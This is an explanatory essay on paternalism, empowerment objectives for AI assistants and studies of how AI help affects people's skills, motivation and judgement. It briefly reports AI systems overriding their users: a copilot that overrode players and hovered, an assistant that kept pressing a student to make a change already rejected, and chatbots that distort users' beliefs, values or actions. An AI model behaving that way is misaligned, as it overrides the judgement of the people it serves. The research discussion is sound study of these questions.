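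When Ana's helper lays out her shirt, he decides nothing for her, and the shirt is just as easy to put on if she knows why it is there. But the overheard remark that calmed a nervous speaker would probably have stopped working if she had realised it was meant for her. Whether the remark fails Dworkin's test depends on whether she would have minded, and many people would be touched to learn that someone had tried to calm them.

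Before the month of the bar examination, the partner could ask the examinee whether she would like him to take over the cooking and not offer encouragement. She might hardly notice his help in the third week, but she would have agreed to it and could tell him to stop.

#### The walking frame

Suppose the physiotherapist now thinks Ana needs a walking frame to get to the bakery safely, and Ana refuses to use one. Her daughter can ask why. Perhaps Ana, who has always been the neighbour who answers the door to everyone, thinks people will start to treat her as an invalid. Dworkin contrasts seat belts, which hardly interfere with driving, with a ban on mountaineering, which could take away part of who someone is. The physiotherapist may see the frame as a minor inconvenience, like a seat belt, while Ana feels that using it would mean losing part of who she is.

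The daughter can tell Ana how likely a fall is and what a broken hip would mean. She can suggest a stick, or a frame that Ana uses only when it is icy. With Ana's agreement, she can leave the frame by the front door. She can't hide Ana's shoes, tell her that the bakery has closed, or get the physiotherapist to exaggerate the danger. If Ana still refuses after hearing the risks and the alternatives, her daughter should accept her decision.

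The daughter has a stake in this too, since she will probably have to look after Ana if Ana falls. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a helmet law partly because injured motorcyclists might become a burden on the public, reasoning he thought very dubious. Almost any risk to one person could burden someone else, so an argument like this could justify nearly any restriction. The daughter can honestly say that she is worried and can't take more time off work, and she can decide how much care she is willing to give. But bringing up her worries every morning until Ana gives in out of guilt is different.

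All this assumes that Ana understands the risk. But her stroke may have left her believing that her leg is as strong as ever. Mill thought we may hold back a man who is about to cross a broken bridge if there is no time to warn him. Soft paternalists accept only this much interference, and would let him go once they were sure he knew about the bridge and wanted to cross. Ana's daughter could likewise stop her at the gate, walk with her and show her a film of her dragging foot.

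If Ana still can't take it in, her situation is more like Carl's than Bob's, and someone else may have to decide about the frame. Her dislike of the frame should still count for a lot, and may be a good reason to offer her an arm instead. She would keep her say over everything the stroke has not affected, including when she goes to the bakery and whom she goes with.

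## Empowerment as a mathematical objective for AI assistants

On many mornings Ana doesn't say what she wants, so a helper has to ask her or guess from the way she looks at the wardrobe. Programmers often build AI assistants to guess. In a model called the assistance game, the assistant tries to bring about whatever the person finds rewarding, but only the person knows what that is, so the assistant has to infer it from their behaviour.

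Guesses about a person's goal go wrong because people make mistakes, change their minds, and want things that aren't on the list of possible goals. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers B and opens that instead. A robot that tried to increase what the person could do would open both B and C. Opening A or D would add nothing, because the person doesn't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

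The second robot never guesses where the person is going. It does need to know which places count as different and which doors the person can use, but those facts may be easier to find out than where the person wants to go.

### Influence measured in bits

The second robot increases what researchers call empowerment. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced this quantity for a different purpose, as something that any animal or robot could increase for its own benefit, whatever its body or surroundings. For example, sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options.

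Counting the available actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treated an agent's actions as a message sent, and what the agent later perceives as the message received. The more the result reveals about the action, the more influence the action had. Mutual information measures this for a given way of choosing actions:

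I(A; S) = Σ p(a) × p(s | a) × log₂ [p(s | a) ÷ p(s)]

A is the sequence of the agent's next n actions, and a is one particular sequence. S is what the agent's sensors register after those actions, and s is one particular reading. The agent takes sequence a with probability p(a), and then gets reading s with probability p(s | a). The probability of reading s, averaged over all the sequences the agent might take, is p(s). Σ means adding up the results for every combination of a and s. The logarithm has base 2, so the total is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

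Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would give:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all p(a)

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It depends on what the agent could do, not what it usually does. *Empowerment – An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

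#### Ana's wardrobe

Suppose Ana has four outfits and we look one step ahead, so n is 1. Her action is to ask for an outfit, and the result is the outfit she ends up wearing.

If she can pick freely, she always gets the outfit she asks for. When she asks for each outfit equally often, p(s) is ¼ and p(s | a) is 1 for the outfit she requested, so the mutual information is log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits. No other mix of requests gives more, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

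If her carer always picks her clothes, her request makes no difference to what she wears. Then p(s | a) equals p(s), so the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and her empowerment is 0 bits, even if the carer chooses well.

Now suppose she has only two outfits to choose from, and her carer brings the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. Her influence is greatest if she asks for each half the time, and the sum is then

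0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

Without mix-ups she would have 1 bit of empowerment, so one mistake in ten reduces it by nearly half. Contingency, the difference her action makes to the chance of an outcome, falls only from 1 to 0.8. If the carer always brings the outfit she didn't ask for, the contingency is −1, but her empowerment is still 1 bit, because she can get the blue outfit by asking for the green one.

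The answer also depends on how far ahead we look. What Ana packs in her suitcase affects what she can wear next week, but a calculation that covers only the next hour would leave that out.

Empowerment also depends on which results we count. Klyubin and colleagues counted only what the agent perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon can see that you are able to make one of your neurons fire, but if you never notice any effect, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment. Researchers who work on assistants have mostly counted states of the world instead, and on that basis Ana's empowerment could include influence over things she never notices.

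### Making room for whatever the person wants

Klyubin and colleagues had agents increase their own empowerment. Du and colleagues trained an assistant to increase someone else's, and called the method Assistance via Empowerment. They contrast two robots in a hallway full of heavy objects. One carries the person to the other end, and the other moves the objects so that the person can walk. Their method aims for the second kind of help. The assistant learns by trial and error to earn a reward:

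reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers requirements unrelated to the person's goal, such as not bumping into things. The number c sets the weight given to the person's empowerment.

In Du and colleagues' first test, a simulated person walked towards a goal on a grid, but blocks too heavy for the person to move stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that inferred the goal from the person's steps. The table shows the results when four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid.

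| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one. When the list was wrong or too long, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, so neither moved again. The assistant that increased empowerment avoided this, but the person took more steps to reach the goal. The step counts make goal inference look somewhat better than it was, because they leave out the failures.

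A real person would probably point at the block or complain, so this test exaggerates the harm of a wrong guess. The gap was also much smaller when the blocks trapped the person in a corner. In that setup, goal inference succeeded 90 to 92 per cent of the time with a wrong or long list, and the empowerment method still succeeded every time.

#### Landing a spacecraft

On a small grid, a program can estimate empowerment by trying many random sequences of moves and counting the different places where the person and the blocks end up. This is too slow or meaningless when positions vary continuously, so Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the end points, which measures how widely they are spread. This works only if chance affects every situation about equally. If one place were windier than another, the wind would spread out the end points there and be mistaken for the person's influence.

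They tested this substitute with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft at a marked site. Each player shared the controls with a copilot, a program that could override the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. After some practice, everyone played 50 rounds with a copilot that earned a bonus for the spread of end points and 50 with one that didn't, in varying order. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the copilot that earned the bonus and 17 per cent with the other.

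Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the copilot kept the spacecraft steadier but left them less able to steer left and right.

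Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site, so the study shows that adding a small empowerment bonus to an ordinary reward can help, but not that empowerment alone is enough. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. And because the player and copilot flew the same spacecraft, the bonus measured what they could do together, not the player's own influence.

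### The influence people actually use

Channel capacity measures the influence a person would have if they chose actions to maximise it, but real people have habits. Suppose Ana can have any of her four outfits but wears the blue one on 70 per cent of mornings and each of the others on 10 per cent. The mutual information between her requests and her clothes is 1.36 bits. If she always wears blue, it is 0 bits, although the capacity is still 2 bits.

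Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, base their objective on this lower number and call it effective empowerment. One reason is practical: an assistant can observe how a person behaves, but not how they would behave if they tried to have as much influence as possible. Their formula is

effective empowerment = the average of Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

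The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The person's action at step t is aₜ, and sₜ is the state of the world when they take it. The state at a randomly chosen later moment is s⁺, and I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) is how much the action reveals about that state to someone who already knows the present one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the person's later influence and sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to be. On average, s⁺ is about ten steps ahead when γ is 0.9 and about a hundred when γ is 0.99. We average the sum over everything that might happen, given how the person and the assistant behave.

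#### Learning to measure it

To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train two scoring programs on records of what happened. Both learn to distinguish states that followed a given moment from states taken from elsewhere in the records, but only one receives the person's action at that moment as input. If that information makes the true future much easier to pick out, the action had a lot of influence. The difference between the two scores becomes the assistant's reward.

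They tested the method on the same kind of grid, with up to ten blocks. On the easiest version it did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. On the harder versions it did better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They also used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 points with the new method, 69.3 with an assistant that acted at random, 39.2 with one that inferred the partner's goals, and 5.1 with the older method. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

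Following a partner's lead like this sounds helpful, but the assistant was tested only with simulated partners, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. The assistant also has to see what the person does, which is easy in a kitchen game but hard in a real kitchen like Ana's.

#### From influence to reward

More influence is useful only if it helps people get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

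√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

Here e is about 2.72, and β describes how reliably the person chooses well. A person with β at 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β nearly always takes the best option. The average reward is taken over all the goals the person might have. Rearranging the formula gives a minimum for this average. If effective empowerment is 4 and β is 2, the average reward must be at least (2.72 ÷ 2) × √4 ≈ 2.7.

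The proof requires four assumptions. The person picks better options more often than worse ones, in the pattern that β describes. Every set of rewards is equally likely, so the person is as likely to want one state of the world as any other. The person can eventually reach any state from any other. Finally, γ is close to 1, so the objective gives weight to outcomes far in the future.

The second assumption is the least realistic. Ana is much more likely to want her cardigan on than in the oven, but the proof weights both goals equally. The guarantee also covers only the average, so it doesn't show that Ana will reach any goal she actually has. And raising the minimum doesn't always raise the reward, which may already have been well above it.

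Myers and colleagues compare the assistant they want with a good parent, who enables a child to make decisions that matter instead of dictating the best outcome. This explains why they prefer to increase a person's influence rather than guess at their goals. But a good parent also knows which of the child's wishes will last, and the formula doesn't account for this.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

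The grid and the kitchen are small environments with simple actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code to programmers as they write. Such assistants often suggest a long block that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. A programmer who accepts it has to find and fix the mistake.

Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and then stop. They cut each finished program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely each next piece was, given everything before it. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold.

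In a hypothetical example that applies the same method to letters, Ana has typed "Dear Sir" to her bank, and the model gives these probabilities for the words she went on to write.

| Next word | Probability of this word | Probability of all the words so far |
|---|---|---|
| or | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Madam | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| I | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| object | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest "or Madam I" and leave the next word to Ana, because she might be about to object, ask a question or thank someone.

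#### How this relates to empowerment

Predictable text reveals little about the person who typed it. Typing it also gives that person little influence over the later text, because the mutual information between their next word and the later text cannot exceed the uncertainty about that word. If the assistant writes the predictable words, the person sooner reaches a point where their choice makes a difference.

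The link to effective empowerment is loose. Ellis and colleagues set γ to 0 in the formula, which counts only the immediate future, but the guarantee about reward needs γ close to 1. A word that is hard to predict may also matter very little. For example, a variable's name can be as unpredictable as the choice of method, but the program would run the same with any name.

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on a language model's attempts at 4,138 programming problems, not on human-written code, so the assistants learned what is predictable in that model's code. The first tests also used a program in place of a human programmer. This simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with the smallest of the three assistants as with the best alternative.

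#### The study with programmers

They then ran a study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the assistant trained to stop, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to about 20 words or symbols per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

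| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also tended to find the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, by 61 per cent to 39, but with only 18 people this difference could easily be chance.

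People accepted a larger share of the trained assistant's suggestions (8.08 per cent of 208, against 6.18 per cent of 333) but probably fewer in total (about 17, against about 21). So they seem to have liked an assistant that wrote less and interrupted less. That might be because it stopped at the right places, or because its suggestions were fewer and shorter. Having people use an untrained assistant with a tighter limit would have helped to separate these explanations, but Ellis and colleagues tried one only in simulations, where it solved fewer problems.

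The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. The assistant in the simulations learned continuations with an overall probability of about 80 per cent or more, whereas the study's cut-off was about 6 per cent. Even fairly predictable text can have a joint probability that low, since 20 words in a row that are each 87 per cent likely have a joint probability of about 6 per cent. Ellis and colleagues chose the looser setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. The formula doesn't supply the threshold, so finding out how much Ana would want an assistant to finish for her requires asking people.

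The reported measures cover participants' preferences and how they used the suggestions, but not whether they wrote better programs or could write the predictable parts themselves afterwards.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Channel capacity describes someone who never picks the wrong action by mistake. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that allows for mistakes. They also think power is the ability to reach goals, which channel capacity measures only indirectly. Like the other researchers, they don't want the assistant to guess a person's actual goal, so it estimates how well the person could reach each goal they might have.

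A goal is any set of states in which the person would have what they want. Heitzig and Potham define a person's capability C for a goal step by step:

- If the goal is already met, C = 1.
- If nothing more can happen and the goal is not met, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average C one step later.

The average depends on a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, including their mistakes, and on how the assistant and everyone else behave. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes a goal worth a little less for each step of delay. Without it, C is the probability that the person reaches the goal.

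The person's individual power combines the capabilities for all their possible goals:

individual power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over the goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. One is that the bits from independent choices should add up, so four outfits and four breakfasts give Ana 2 + 2 = 4 bits. Another is that a person should have more power if they are certain to reach one goal than if they have a 50% chance of reaching each of two, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2.

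#### Why half a chance of four outfits is worth nothing

Suppose Ana's four outfits are in two closed bags, two in each. She picks a bag, and her carer pulls out one of its outfits without looking. Whichever outfit she wants, she can choose the right bag, so she has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. With ζ at 2 and no discount for delay, her individual power is

log₂ [4 × (½)²] = log₂ 1 = 0 bits

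*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to compare a choice between two coin tosses with a choice between two certain outcomes. If ζ were 1, the bags would give Ana log₂ (4 × ½) = 1 bit, the same as a choice between two certain outfits.

The next table compares this measure with channel capacity for the situations so far. It assumes that Ana makes no mistakes and that only the four outfits count as goals. Heitzig and Potham's full rules also include a goal that she has already reached, which would raise the lower values and keep her power from falling below zero.

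| Ana's situation | Channel capacity | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks freely among four outfits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Picks between two outfits, with the wrong one arriving 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Picks between two closed bags of two outfits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always gets the same outfit from her carer | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gets one of the four at random | 0 bits | −2 bits |

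The two measures disagree most about the bags. We can tell from Ana's outfit which bag she picked, so her choice carried a full bit of information. But she may well care more about getting the cardigan than about which bag it came from, and she has only a 50% chance of getting it.

The last row is one reason Heitzig and Potham prefer an exponent of 2. With that value, someone whose outcomes depend entirely on chance is as far below zero as someone with full control is above it. This symmetry is not evidence that people care about reliability to exactly that degree.

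#### Several people at once

The other objectives in this section concern one person, but an assistant may affect several. Heitzig and Potham combine individuals' power so that a loss to someone who has little power counts for more than the same loss to someone who has a lot. If Ana and her neighbour each have 1 bit of power, and the parameter that controls this weighting is 1 or higher, no increase in the neighbour's power could make up for taking away Ana's only bit.

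They also don't want the assistant to maximise the total, because its model of the world may be wrong and the measure almost certainly misses some important kinds of power. Their rule instead makes the assistant more likely to take higher-scoring actions, without always taking the best one.

#### How many options to offer

Since channel capacity grows with every distinct option, an assistant that maximised it would offer Ana as many outfits as it could find. Heitzig and Potham show that their measure leads to a limited menu, because they assume that people choose the wrong item more often when there are more items. Ana picks the outfit she wants with probability

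e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1)

where k is the number of outfits on offer and β again describes how reliably she chooses. Each extra outfit adds a goal she could reach but lowers her chance of reaching the others. Her individual power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1). The table works this out for β = 2 and ζ = 2.

| Outfits on offer | Chance of picking the one she wants | Individual power | Channel capacity |
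|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 71% | 1.02 bits | 2 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 bits | 4.58 bits |

Six outfits are best in this example. At β = 3 the best number would be 19.

The result follows from Heitzig and Potham's assumption that Ana always knows what she wants and sometimes picks something else by accident. Experiments on choice support this assumption only in part, because large sets of options mostly troubled people who couldn't easily compare them or didn't know what they liked. An assistant using the model would need a different β for Ana's wardrobe, which she knows well, than for a list of rehabilitation programmes.

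#### When to ask "are you sure?"

Mistakes also give the assistant a reason to check an instruction before acting on it. Suppose Ana has said the wrong word one time in ten since her stroke, and she asks for a taxi to one of two places, the hospital or her daughter's house. The assistant can order the taxi at once or ask her to confirm one or more times. It orders the taxi if all her answers agree and starts again if they don't. Each answer takes a step, and each step makes the taxi worth 1 per cent less to her.

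| Times Ana has to confirm | Her capability for the destination she wants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.958 |

Asking Ana to confirm once is best. This catches most slips, and the delay and false alarms from a second confirmation would outweigh the benefit of preventing more wrong taxis. If Ana made many more mistakes, asking again could become less useful, because she would often fail to confirm a correct instruction. The assistant always obeys in the end, since she could not reach her destination otherwise.

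According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask Ana whether she meant what she said. The calculation starts from her words and measures how reliably the taxi follows them, so a wrong word that reliably sends her to the wrong place doesn't lower the score.

Heitzig and Potham prove these results for small, simplified situations. They leave the methods for larger situations, and the tests, to a companion paper. Until someone runs such tests, an assistant's behaviour will depend heavily on the figures its designers choose for human error. If the designers overestimate how often Ana gets things wrong, the assistant will offer her too few outfits and may keep asking whether she really wants to go to her daughter's.

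## What happens to people helped by AI assistants

Most of the programmers who tried the coding assistant trained on empowerment preferred it, but nobody tested afterwards how well they programmed without it. Other researchers have run that kind of test with ordinary AI assistants, which companies train partly on what people say they like.

Testing people without the assistant matters because good work done with it is weak evidence of what they can do alone. Suppose Ana starts using a chatbot for her letters to the bank. The letters will improve on the first day, but we will find out whether she has learned to write them or forgotten how only when the chatbot is down. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' records cover millions of conversations but show only the assisted work. Experiments can test what people do unaided, but the largest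 have had only about a thousand participants.

### Taking the assistant away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and then the researchers removed it without warning. They had given it each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right result. The comparison group never had an assistant.

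Everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake and could skip problems. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, which they worked on without help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
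|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but almost anyone with GPT-5 could solve that many. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the comparison group lost more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before anyone had AI and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in solving was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the first experiment.

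There is good evidence that people solved fewer problems after losing the assistant, and somewhat weaker evidence that they gave up more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to tasks taking seconds, so unaided work feels harder, and that they never find out what they can do alone. Mackey offered a similar explanation for why children gave up sooner after an adult finished their task.

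There are simpler possible explanations. The comparison group had practised on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers. Someone who has just seen a machine do fractions instantly may also see little point in doing three more by hand for the same pay. Ryan and Deci would call that amotivation, but the person has lost interest in the task rather than the ability to persist.

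GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a newer model could hardly have given better answers, and the result should stay relevant longer than most. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately. In André Barcaui's 2025 trial of 120 students, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the traditional way.

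AI help can hinder professionals' learning too. Fan describes a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and the doctors may have been busier or their patients healthier in the second period.

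### Answers, hints and practice

A helper who teaches Ana to dress leaves her better able to dress herself the next morning than one who dresses her. The closest AI equivalent is a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025. One group practised with a tutor built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, that would give them answers. A second group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead, and a third had no AI.

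| | Practice with help, compared with no AI | Later exam without help, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gave answers | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | No detectable loss |

The researchers decided who got which tutor, so the difference between the tutors caused the difference in results. The results for the hint version are less encouraging than they look, because although students did more than twice as well during practice, the trial is cited as showing that they avoided a loss in the exam, not that they learned more than students without AI.

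People also use the same assistant in different ways. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the comparison group's 77. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference. The 12 per cent who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent, although they had practised in much the same way as the comparison group. These non-users were probably keener or better at fractions, even though the pretest had not shown a significant difference.

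In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The help may have held them back, or slower people may have been more likely to ask for it.

Hints can also leave too much to the learner. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback that AI gave on their work. Students who received specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. Novices who are prompted to reflect may not know what to reflect on. However, the trial's main result concerns revision, not later skill.

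#### When people gain skill

Some people become more capable. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding with empathy while AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a very large effect. In a trial of 211 people by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes (2026), those who had earlier had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on supervised tests without AI than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

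Fan thinks the results differ because of who does the thinking. People learn by recalling a method, noticing a mistake and correcting it, so an assistant that does this for them saves effort but removes the practice. In Kumar's trial, people had to produce every response and the AI commented on it. In Bastani's answer group, students could leave the whole problem to the tutor.

This explanation fits most of the trials, but none of them tested it directly. Researchers can assign a student a tutor that gives hints, but they can't make her think about them. She may click through five hints until the last one amounts to an answer, while another student who is given a full solution may check every line. In the trials that recorded such habits, people chose them themselves, and stronger students may choose better ones.

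Yao (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026) found a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, between 2018 and 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Yao suggests that contests that ban AI select people who use it alongside practice rather than in place of it. The elite users may also have been motivated enough to improve regardless of their tools.

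The quality of the research is uneven. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, of which only 21 per cent had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power. Small studies tend to be published when their results are striking, which could exaggerate both the harms and the gains.

### Willingness and ownership

A person can keep a skill but stop caring about the work. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. Over one semester in late 2025, teams of four or five designed and built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI tools such as GitHub Copilot. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held four focus groups with eight of the teams.

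Many students had never used the technologies the project required and felt they had too little time to learn them, so they had AI set up the system. Some then could not follow the code. When it broke, they asked the same AI again or tried another. Several said they felt ashamed, or emotionally cut off from the project. One called months of prompting "pointless", and another said the result "doesn't feel like my work".

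Cassee and colleagues explain this with self-determination theory. Deadlines that the students could not influence undermined their autonomy, and working beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did made them feel less competent. A student who began the course wanting to learn might end up working only to meet the deadlines, and then see no point in the work.

On this account, most of the pressure came from the timetable, and the AI offered a way to cope with it. But a few students felt pressured by the AI. One said it kept insisting on a change they had already decided against, and they reconsidered because they thought it knew better.

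Other students kept control of their projects or regained it. Halfway through, the teachers gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI and eased the deadlines. One team, whose project had failed badly, spent three hours watching tutorials together and concluded that the AI had been handling their software framework poorly. Some students had the AI work in small steps they could test, or edited its plans before it wrote any code. One student said they gave it only tasks they already knew how to do.

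One of these students still relied heavily on AI in the second half but felt more in control after keeping each conversation to a single problem. Cassee and colleagues interpret this as the student regaining judgement while still relying on AI, much as Ana can ask someone to dress her and stay in charge.

The study cannot show how common any of this was. It had no comparison group, and the researchers chose not to count how many students gave up control. Some students also found the project pointless, which would have made them less enthusiastic with or without AI.

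Two small experiments give less cause for concern. In a 2025 trial by Yizhou Fan and colleagues, 117 people wrote essays with different kinds of support. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to intrinsic motivation or how much people learned. Rudrajit Choudhuri and colleagues gave 22 students three short programming tasks. Those who used ChatGPT were more frustrated than those who used ordinary resources, but there was no reliable difference in how capable the two groups felt.

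The Victoria students worked on their project for months, whereas an essay takes an hour or two. Questionnaires may also miss the problem. After each half of the project, nearly all the students who answered the survey agreed that AI saved time or helped their team reach its goals. Fifteen of 37 students, and later 14 of 38, disagreed that it had helped them learn software architecture, but the survey showed no other sign of trouble. Students expressed the shame and the loss of ownership when they described the work in their own words.

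According to Lane (2026), in *AIED's Unfinished Mission*, self-determination theory predicts that AI tools can make learners feel in charge while control over the work passes to the tool. Lane presents no new data, but if the argument is right, asking people how free they feel may not reliably measure their autonomy. Schulz and Speck (2026), in *Conceptualising Reflective Use*, expect that AI can widen what people are able to do, but can also narrow their choices by arranging the options beforehand. They drew on earlier research and discussions with a few experts, and did not measure either effect.

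### Judgement

Ana might also use a chatbot to think through a quarrel, and no exam could show whether it had helped. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that exams can't measure. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025, about 60 per cent of them with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

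They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. This differs from having low empowerment as measured in bits, because someone can have great influence over what happens next and use it to act on a false belief.

Suppose Ana complains to a chatbot that her daughter won't let her walk to the bakery alone. If the chatbot has heard only Ana's side and says her daughter wants to control her, Ana may come to believe something false. If it tells her that independence should matter more to her than getting on with her family, she may adopt a priority she doesn't really hold. If it writes an angry message and she sends it unchanged, she may have done something she would never have done herself. Sharma and colleagues call these risks reality distortion,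 value judgement distortion and action distortion.

Losing a skill does not count unless the person needs it to see clearly or act on her values. The example given is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Deferring to someone does not count either, as long as the beliefs, judgements and actions of the person deferring remain sound.

#### What they measured

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

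| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

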